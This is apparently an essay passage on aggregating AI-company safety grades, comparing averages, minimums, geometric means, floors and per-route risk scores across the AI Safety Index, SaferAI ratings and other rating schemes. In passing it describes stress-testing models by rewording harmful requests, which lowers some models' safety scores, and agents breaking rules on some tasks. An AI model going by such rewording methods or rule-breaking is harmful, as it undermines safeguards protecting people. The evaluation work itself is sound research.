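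Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rank in the same order under the geometric mean, but this is only weak support for averaging. Anthropic's grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, so any rule that never penalises a higher grade would rank them in this order or produce a tie. Under the weakest-link rule, Anthropic and OpenAI tie because each company's lowest grade is a D+, in existential safety. Anthropic's lead under averaging comes entirely from domains where both companies score above a D+.

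The other six companies all have an F in existential safety, so their minimum and geometric mean are both zero. Both rules therefore give Meta and Mistral the same score, although Meta's published score is four times Mistral's.

For the geometric mean, this is partly an effect of using letter grades. An F seems to cover every score below 0.7, and Mistral's Fs can't all be zeros. Mistral has five Fs and one D-, and its published average is 0.33. Even the highest possible D-, just under 1.0, would add less than 0.17 to that average. If every F stood for 0.35, the middle of its range, the six companies' geometric means would run from about 0.4 for Mistral to 1.0 for Meta, in the same order as the means of their letter grades. All six would still tie under the weakest-link rule.

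A geometric mean can depend heavily on the difference between two scores that receive the same letter grade. Meta gets zero overall with a zero in existential safety, but would get about 0.8 with a 0.1, which is also an F. Applying a geometric mean to the index therefore requires the unrounded domain scores.

### A dimension with no mark

None of these calculations includes weight security, because the index doesn't grade it. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess "critical practices such as cybersecurity investments to protect model weights", since companies rarely disclose them. It instead considers how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. These risks seem to be mainly what a model could do to other people's computers, and a company could assess them well while guarding its own computers badly. The index does give some credit for written security plans under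 safety frameworks, where reviewers credited Google DeepMind for tying its plans to RAND's security levels.

Leaving the weakest link out of a grade is worse than giving it too little weight. In the imaginary company with marks of 9, 9, 9 and 1, the 1 might be for the security of its model weights. If security counts for only 5% of the grade, the company's average is 8.6, but anyone who reads the separate marks will see the 1 and can give it more weight or take the minimum. If nobody marks security at all, the company has three 9s and gets 9 under every rule, including the weakest-link rule.

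Omitting a dimension from an average has the same effect as assuming the company did as well on it as it did on average elsewhere. Here, that means giving the company a 9 for security when it deserves a 1. Omitting security also worsens the company's incentives. If security had a weight of 5%, improving it would still raise the company's score slightly, but if it isn't graded, the company can raise its score by moving staff from security to anything that is.

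Leaving out model-weight security matters less for the ranking at the top of the index. If the institute added it as a seventh domain that counted equally, OpenAI would have to beat Anthropic there by more than 2.7 grade points to overtake it, based on the published letter grades. That is roughly the gap between an A and a D+. Google DeepMind would have to beat OpenAI by more than 0.9 points to overtake it. The ranking of the top two is therefore fairly safe, but readers still can't tell whether either company could prevent the theft of its model weights. Under the weakest-link rule, any security grade below a D+ would become the overall grade for Anthropic or OpenAI.

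Omitting security would also matter less if companies that do well in other areas reliably did well in security too. The best available check is a set of ratings that includes security, though it assesses only what companies have put in writing.

### How a low mark disappears

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the safety frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, grouped into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The institute uses the same structure for its safety frameworks domain, but its own reviewers do the grading.

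Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. If we apply the best-shot rule across companies, taking the best score any of them achieved on each criterion, the weighted average is 54%. Companies could therefore improve a lot by copying each other, but none has a framework that combines all these best scores.

Containment, SaferAI's term for the security measures that protect a model's weights, counts for about 4.4% of a company's overall score. Amazon scored 74% on containment and Meta 10%. That 64-point lead adds only 2.8 points to Amazon's overall score, and Meta still finished ahead, with 21% to Amazon's 18%. A separate group of criteria, on how secure a model must be at each level of danger, counts for about 1.7% of the overall score. Meta scored 38% on those criteria and Amazon 25%.

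Across the twelve companies, the overall score correlates with the containment score at only about 0.44, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in containment and is a poor substitute for a security mark. All the criteria for safeguards against theft, misuse and loss of control together carry one-eighth of the total weight. That weighting is understandable in a rating of risk-management documents, but a reader might easily mistake the overall percentage for a measure of protection.

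These scores rate what the companies have written. Amazon scored well on containment because its framework has nearly three pages of details such as encryption standards. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. They cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card although it promised in its framework to share test results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 policy, and SaferAI has since updated its ratings.

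Meta's lead over Amazon illustrates a general problem with weighted averages. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, calls it "compensatory masking" and gives a short proof. The paper is about software that reads invoices and bank statements, but the proof applies to any weighted average.

1. Let each dimension have a mark from 0 to 1 and a positive weight, with the weights summing to 1. Call the weight of the critical dimension w.
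2. Company A gets 0 on the critical dimension and 1 on all the others. Its average is 1 − w.
3. Company B gets the same mark, b, on every dimension. Its average is b.
4. Choose any b above 0 but below 1 − w. Company A now has the higher average, although company B is better on the critical dimension.

If the critical dimension has a weight of 40%, for instance, company A gets 0.6 and beats a company that scores 0.5 on every dimension. Raising the weight to 90% doesn't prevent this, because company A then gets 0.1 and still beats a company that scores 0.05 on every dimension.

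The proof shows that masking can always happen, but not how often it does. That depends on the weight. A company that is behind by d on the critical dimension can still come out ahead if its average lead on the other dimensions is more than

d × w/(1 − w)

If a company scores d points below a rival in a domain with a weight of 40%, it needs an average lead of two-thirds of d across the other domains to match the rival's overall score. In the AI Safety Index, where each domain has a weight of one-sixth, it needs a fifth of d. For containment in SaferAI's ratings, it needs less than a twentieth of d, so even a very large deficit in security is easy to make up elsewhere.

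Masking also occurs in the index itself. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both rank above xAI, although xAI has better grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks. They are ahead largely because they got a C- for current harms, where xAI got an F. This ranking would mislead someone who cared mainly about testing for dangerous abilities.

Other formulas reduce the problem without removing it. Under the geometric mean, the company with 9, 9, 9 and 1 gets about 5.2 and beats a company with 5 on everything. Even the minimum can rank a company above one that scores better on the dimension labelled critical. With two dimensions, a company with 2 on both beats one with 3 on the critical dimension and 1 on the other. But the lower-ranked company then has an even lower score on another dimension, which may be just as dangerous.

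### Scorecards that disagree

Small changes in the weights can reverse a close ranking. SaferAI put Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI overall, but OpenAI was ahead on two of the four dimensions, identifying risks and analysing them. If those two had counted for 30% each instead of 25%, and the other two for 20% each, OpenAI would have come first.

The choice of what to score can matter even more. SaferAI scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, which computes a percentage from its own weighted categories, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, and the AI Safety Index also puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that they counted only the commitments in each framework. Meta's contained more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases that left it free to decide later.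 The other scorecards also covered areas such as safety research.

These results don't contradict each other, but someone who saw only the totals would find them hard to reconcile. AI Lab Watch's scores are also out of date, since the site was last updated in September 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy and before the security incidents of 2026. The index's evidence ends in June, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July or the pause that followed.

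### When one weakness lowers the value of other marks

Averaging counts each mark separately, but a weakness in one dimension can reduce the value of a strength in another. A similar dispute in data privacy concerns the "Five Safes", a framework that government agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain have used to decide when to share data derived from personal records. It covers the safety of projects, people, data, settings and outputs. Its supporters compare these to the sliders on a graphic equaliser, since raising one can make up for lowering another.

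Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020), in *Not fit for Purpose*, think a house of cards is a better comparison. Suppose an agency gives data to a researcher it has not vetted carefully. It might try to compensate by using a secure remote system, but the researcher can take screenshots. It might require a worthwhile project, but the researcher writes the project description and can lie in it. The agency may rate the setting and the project highly, but the safety of both depends on whether the researcher can be trusted.

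The argument rests on examples rather than measurements, and comparing the framework to a house of cards overstates how much its parts depend on each other. Culnane and colleagues doubt that a badly chosen project would make the people involved less trustworthy, so the dependence runs mainly in one direction. They also think some strong technical protections could make the rest of the framework unnecessary. One is differential privacy, which limits what published statistics can reveal about any individual. In that case, one strong protection could be enough, as under the best-shot rule.

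An AI company's filters similarly depend on the executives who can switch them off. If those executives are unreliable, an average would include a low mark for governance but leave the mark for filters unchanged. A low governance mark should therefore make readers less confident in the other marks too.

### The case for averages

A single average is easy to understand and remember. Axios reported in one sentence that Anthropic came first with only a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Few people will study 37 indicators for each of nine companies, and public pressure may depend on a result that fits in a headline. Lonkar accepts that composite scores can be useful, and objects only to using them to certify that something is safe.

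An average is also less sensitive to marking errors than the lowest mark is. Suppose a company deserves 2.0 in all six domains, but each mark is typically 0.3 too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the average will typically be off by only about 0.12. The lowest of the six marks will be about 1.6 on average, because it comes from whichever domain the reviewers marked most harshly.

This advantage shrinks when the errors have a shared cause. The institute's reviewers all worked from the same evidence, most of which the companies had chosen to publish. If a company's documents overstate its performance in every domain, averaging the domains won't remove the error. The institute also warns that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

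An average also rises with partial progress. Meta's rose from 1.10 to 1.32 between the last two editions, moving it from sixth place to fourth. Because Meta has an F in existential safety, under the weakest-link rule it could raise its other five domains to an A without improving its overall grade, so it would have little reason to start with the improvements it finds easiest. With those five As, its average would be 3.33, a B+. Whether that is too generous depends on how much the five As protect against the dangers covered by the F.

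Full compensation seems most reasonable for domains that aren't layers of defence on any route to catastrophe. Much of information sharing is like this. Publishing a model's standing instructions or signing a voluntary code does not directly stop a thief or a malicious customer, and doing neither doesn't weaken a company's other safeguards. Adding up points for such steps is a fair way to measure openness. A few of the domain's indicators are closer to safeguards. For example, reporting serious incidents to governments and other companies could help them prevent the next one.

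Letting openness offset a lack of protection is harder to justify. Information sharing is the best or joint-best domain for six of the nine companies, including the top three. Without it, the mean of Anthropic's letter grades would fall from 2.55 to 2.40, OpenAI's from 2.10 to 1.98, and Google DeepMind's from 1.95 to 1.80. These changes are small and don't affect the order, but Mistral would have only Fs.

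## How should a scorecard treat a weakness that nothing else can offset?

An assessor who wants a scorecard to show a critical weakness can design it in at least five ways. It can report only the lowest mark, take the geometric mean of the marks, average them but require a minimum for each, list them with no total, or give a separate score for each route to catastrophe.

Suppose an invented company scores 3 out of 10 for weight security, 7 for testing, 8 for oversight and 6 for governance. The scorecard sets a floor of 5, and a company with any mark below it can get at most 4 overall. Assessors put the chance that one serious attempt or incident leads to catastrophe at 20% for theft, 0.4% for misuse and 2% for loss of control. Weight security is the company's only defence against theft.

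| Design | All marks known | Security unknown, gap left out | Security unknown, gap counted as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, for comparison | 6 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Minimum | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | about 5.6 | about 7.0 | 0 |
| Average with floors | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Profile with no total | 3, 7, 8, 6 | blank, 7, 8, 6 | 0, 7, 8, 6 |
| Score per route | theft 20%, misuse 0.4%, loss of control 2% | theft unknown, others unchanged | theft 100%, others unchanged |

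If assessors ignore missing marks, every design that gives a total rewards the company for hiding its security mark. The reward is largest under the minimum and the average with floors, the two designs meant to be strict about weak marks. Counting a missing mark as zero removes the reward, but it makes a company with excellent, secret security look as though it had none.

Statistical methods for filling gaps in data are little help here. Most of them assume that data are missing for reasons unrelated to the missing values, according to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), and no statistical test can show whether that is so. In the handbook's example of data that break this assumption, rich households are less likely to report their income. Companies with poor security may likewise have the most reason not to disclose it.

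Publishing a range would be more honest. If security could score anywhere from 0 to 10, the invented company's plain average would lie between 5.25 and 7.75, and its minimum between 0 and 6. An outside auditor could narrow these ranges without revealing any secrets by confirming only that security was above the floor, which would raise the lowest possible average to 6.5.

### The cost of a strict minimum

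Scoring a company by its lowest mark assumes that no strength offsets any weakness. Among real improvements, only better security would raise the invented company's score, until security reaches 6 and governance has to improve too. But the company could also raise its score with no change in protection if it persuaded the assessors to merge security and testing into one mark for technical safeguards. The average of 3 and 7 is 5, so its minimum would rise from 3 to 5.

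An older American standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that encrypt data, sets a module's overall rating at its lowest rating in any rated area of its design. Laboratories rate these areas from 1 to 4, as NIST's *CMVP FIPS 140-2 Standards and Documents* explains, and the module must also meet every requirement in the areas that have no levels. The certificate lists the separate ratings too, and NIST warns buyers that one of them may matter more than the overall rating, depending on the risks they face.

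The rule suits an encryption device better than a company, partly because laboratories can test a device against written requirements. Marks for a company's safety depend more on judgement, so they contain more error, which pulls the minimum down. Suppose again that a company deserves 2.0 in each of six domains, but that each mark now has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of six such draws falls on average 1.27 standard deviations below the true value, so the expected minimum is

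2.0 − 1.27 × 0.5 ≈ 1.37

If the assessors split the six domains into twelve, each with the same error, the expected minimum would fall to about 1.19 even though the company had not changed.

This would matter less if every company lost the same amount, but a company with even marks loses the most. A company that deserves 1.5 in one domain and 3.5 in the other five nearly always gets its lowest mark in the weak domain, so its expected minimum is about 1.5. On average, the minimum therefore ranks it above the even company, which has no true score below 2.0, even though the minimum is meant to rank companies by their weakest domain.

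Four independent assessments of each domain would halve the error and raise the even company's expected minimum to about 1.68. The problem also shrinks when one mark is far below the rest. An error of half a point hardly matters for the invented company, because its security mark is three points below the next lowest. The minimum therefore works well for finding a large gap but poorly for ranking companies whose marks are close together.

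### What happened when the United Nations stopped averaging

The geometric mean is gentler. The United Nations Development Programme has used it since 2010, in place of the arithmetic mean, to combine a country's life expectancy, schooling and income in the Human Development Index. NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* defends the idea behind the change, that the less a country has of something, the more it should benefit from an improvement.

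The OECD handbook also says that a geometric mean gives a stronger incentive than a plain average to improve low scores. At the invented company, one more point for security would raise the geometric mean by about 0.42, while one more point for oversight would raise it by about 0.17. Either improvement would raise a plain average by 0.25. The handbook adds that countries with low scores prefer the plain average, and companies with low scores presumably do too.

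The new index drew heavy criticism for the trade-offs it implied. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income would offset the loss of a year of life expectancy. In Zimbabwe, then the poorest country in the index, it was 51 cents per person per year, so a policy that raised annual income by 52 cents a person and cut life expectancy by a year would have raised the country's score. In the richest countries, the figure was about $9,000.

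Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, objects that the geometric mean can hide changes that the United Nations wanted it to show. If a country scores 0.5 for life expectancy, 0.4 for schooling and 0 for income, its Human Development Index is zero, and it stays at zero even if the life expectancy score rises to 0.8. Zimbabwe came close to this, with an income score of about 0.01, because its income was $176 a head on a scale that started at $163. Anand cites a calculation that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo. He recommends going back to the arithmetic mean, but UNDP's *Technical Notes* (2025) still define the index as a geometric mean.

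Part of this criticism applies directly to AI scorecards. A geometric mean depends heavily on where the scale begins, which is often arbitrary. A company with marks of 9, 9, 9 and 0 has a geometric mean of zero. If the assessors add one point to every mark, so that the scale runs from 1 to 11, the same company gets about 5.6. A company with one very low mark would also have good reason to seek the easiest way to raise it, perhaps by publishing a policy that it hardly follows.

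Anand's moral objection, that a year of life should count equally in every country, applies less well here, because a better filter has value only through the harm it prevents. If executives often switch the filters off, improving them achieves less, and multiplying the two scores makes sense. But better filters reduce misuse by the same amount whether or not a thief could steal the weights, so the geometric mean would give a company with poor weight security too little credit for them.

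### Floors under an average

Euro NCAP, Europe's best-known car safety rating, combines floors with averages. Its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) gives a car up to 100 points in each of four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. A car needs at least 80% in every stage for five stars, 70% for four, and so on down to 40% for one. Euro NCAP calls this the "worst score principle". It sets lower thresholds for the first two stages in 2026 and 2027 to give manufacturers time to adapt.

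Points within a stage still add up, so strong results can hide a weak one. The BMW iX3 earned five stars this year with 86% for crash protection, although it scored only 17% for protecting the pelvis of a pedestrian or cyclist (Autotouring, 2026). Good results in side and frontal impacts made up the difference. A floor therefore catches only weaknesses large enough to pull the whole category's score below it. An AI scorecard with a floor under "technical safeguards" would still let a company offset poor weight security with good filters.

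Euro NCAP partly deals with this through "backstops". A car that passes all four thresholds still can't get five stars if certain body regions are rated red, the worst rating. Euro NCAP also gives no credit in the main frontal tests for braking automatically for pedestrians and cyclists unless the car's bodywork gives some protection to people it hits. An AI scorecard could similarly give no credit for filters that a single executive can turn off.

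Floors also create cliffs in the overall score. If the invented company raised its security mark from 3 to 4.9, its overall score would stay at 4, and the next tenth of a point would lift it to 6.5. Companies just below the floor have a strong reason to improve, or to argue with the assessors. Those far below it have little reason to start, and those just above it can stop improving. Euro NCAP softens the cliff by letting a car move up to five surplus points from one stage to the next, mainly to make ratings more stable. Under the full thresholds, a car with 77% for safe driving and 84% for crash avoidance could still get five stars. Points can move only between neighbouring stages, on the reasoning that these address some of the same crashes. Under a similar rule, an AI company could move a few surplus points from oversight to testing, but not to weight security.

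Errors in the marks also cause problems for floors. In the earlier example, the company deserves 2.0 in all six domains and the error is 0.5. If each domain had a floor of 1.5, the company would fail at least one floor about 65% of the time. With four independent assessments of each domain, it would fail about 13% of the time. This is a reason to set few floors and to measure carefully in the domains that have them.

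Assessors must also decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. Lonkar gives it to the people at risk. A system passes only if the upper confidence bound on its error rate, a pessimistic estimate that allows for chance, is below the limit. If a tester shows this way that six error rates are each below one in a thousand, with 95% confidence in each, the overall confidence that all six conclusions are correct could be as low as 70%. Keeping it at 95% would take about 4,800 error-free trials for each limit, instead of about 3,000. Lonkar also wants the limits fixed before anyone sees the results, because it is tempting to relax a limit that a finished product has narrowly missed.

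### Keeping safety out of the average

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models as agents, leaves safety out of its overall score. That score averages three dimensions: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with changed conditions, and whether its confidence matches its success. The paper reports safety separately and treats any deterioration in it as breaking a hard constraint, because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

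The paper's own formula for safety shows how misleading an average could be. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks on which the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of those violations. The worst violations have a severity of 1, so an agent that commits only the worst violations, on 1% of tasks, scores 0.99. If it scored 0.9 on each of the other dimensions, safety would be its highest score, and including it would raise the average to about 0.92 despite the agent's dangerous behaviour.

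A separate score does not fully solve this, because an agent can still score well if its severe violations are rare. An agent that commits minor violations, with a severity of 0.25, on 4% of tasks also gets 0.99, so a limit on the combined score would treat these two agents the same. Rabanser and colleagues also measure frequency and severity separately, so a developer could set a limit specifically on severe harm.

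### Letting readers choose

A profile that lists marks without a total doesn't require an assumption about whether strength in one area can offset weakness in another. Companies get credit for any improvement that readers care about, and a missing mark appears as a blank. But somebody will probably add up the marks anyway, and companies can advertise their best one. The OECD handbook describes several ways to make profiles easier to read, such as colouring each mark by how good it is or showing it beside the marks of the best, worst and average performers.

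The dashboard in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) gives readers a total score and lets them choose how it is calculated. It covers the four risks in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It scores 18 models on 1,188 items from public safety tests. The researchers reworded each item in several ways and placed it in a realistic working situation. Readers can see a model's average over these versions or a worst-case score that counts only its lowest result on each item.

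Scores are 14 to 37 points lower in the worst case than on average. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 31B both average about 72, but in the worst case Llama drops to 36 and Gemma only to 50. Someone comparing only their averages would miss that rephrasing a request can degrade Llama's behaviour much more than Gemma's.

The dashboard's worst-case score is the average, across all items, of the lowest result for each item, so good behaviour on one item still makes up for bad behaviour on another. A model could help with every request about one weapon and still get a respectable score if it refused everything else.

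The worst-case score is also noisy, as any minimum is, because each extra version of an item can lower it but never raise it. Some versions may also be unfair tests. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of rewritten items kept the original harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation did. Some of the worst-case results therefore probably come from faulty versions. The gaps between models are more informative than how far the scores fall, since every model faced the same versions.

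Readers may need help with such choices. In a survey of 21 people who had explored the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. The sample is tiny, and respondents may have overestimated their understanding.

### A score for each route

Of the five designs, only a score per route lets layers on the same route compensate for each other without letting one route compensate for another. Suppose the invented company leaves dangerous biology out of its model's training data, and this stops half of the thieves and malicious customers who would otherwise succeed. The risk of theft leading to catastrophe falls from 20% to 10%. The company's weight security is no better, so its minimum score stays at 3, and the other scores change only if one of the four marks covers training data.

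This design also handles some missing data well. Adding a layer can never make a route riskier, so assessors can leave out any layer they know nothing about and treat the result as an upper limit. If three layers against misuse fail independently 10%, 20% and 20% of the time, and the company won't discuss the last, assessors would report a risk of at most 2% instead of 0.4%. Theft has only one layer, so leaving it out gives a limit of 100%, which is correct when readers have no evidence of protection.

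The main difficulty is that the probabilities are mostly guesses. A percentage looks more exact than a letter grade but may rest on less evidence. A company could also make a route look safe by listing many layers that all fail for the same reason, so assessors would need results from testing the layers together. They would also have to think of every route, since an unlisted route gets no score.

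### Duties that the law does not average

Legislators have mostly avoided combining safety requirements into a single score. New York's RAISE Act sets separate duties for companies that train the largest models, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes. All of these companies must publish reports on their models and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. An excellent framework does not excuse a company that misses the 72-hour deadline.

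New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state opened registration in November 2026 and that its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law a week later. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and that an Illinois law starts in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

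Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Under the act as adopted in 2024, these duties began in August 2025 and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Emmerson and colleagues stress that their dashboard does not measure compliance, and note that the law leaves open which technical tests would count as good evidence.

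Separate duties work like floors, but these are weak protection against catastrophe. Most require a company to write or report something, and a company could comply with them all and still have poor safeguards. According to Chip Dispatch, New York's fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $500 million might simply pay the first fine, which would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. As Bot Mutiny summarises the law, theft of model weights is a critical incident if it results in death or injury, which seems to leave out a theft whose consequences nobody has seen yet.

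The new laws will also do less to fill the gaps in public scorecards than one might hope. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, so the state may learn about a company's failures without the people grading that company finding out.

### Which design for which use?

For ranking companies, the best choice seems to be an average with a few floors, published beside the full profile. Averaging reduces the effect of noise in the marks and gives credit for partial progress. The floors should cover only dimensions that are the only defence on some route to catastrophe, and weight security is the clearest candidate. Euro NCAP uses floors to determine a car's stars, and a weighted average only to pick the best car in each class at the end of the year. A company that won't provide evidence on a floor should appear as unrated on it, with its total shown as a range. A strict minimum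 would be worse for ranking because it is more sensitive to noise and can leave many companies tied. Applied to the AI Safety Index, it left six of the nine companies tied at zero.

Even then, a small gap between two companies' averages is weak evidence that one is better. With six domains and an error of 0.5 in each, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.3, so two companies half a point apart could easily be equally good.

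Conditions for releasing a model should not use an average. The developer should have to show that the risk on each route is below a limit set beforehand, and missing evidence should count as failure, since the developer can gather more evidence or wait. It makes more sense to set the limit for the route than for each dimension, because a developer that has removed dangerous knowledge from a model may then need less weight security but would still have to meet a fixed security minimum. The limit still has to be strict enough to matter. In the ransomware simulation, a minimum that was too low did not protect the firms that met it.

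To decide its own spending, a company needs a risk estimate for each route and the cost of improving the defences there, as in the earlier three-route example, rather than a grade. A plain average would give a point for oversight the same weight as a point for security, even though theft is the example company's largest risk and would remain so if the true figure were 4% instead of 20%.
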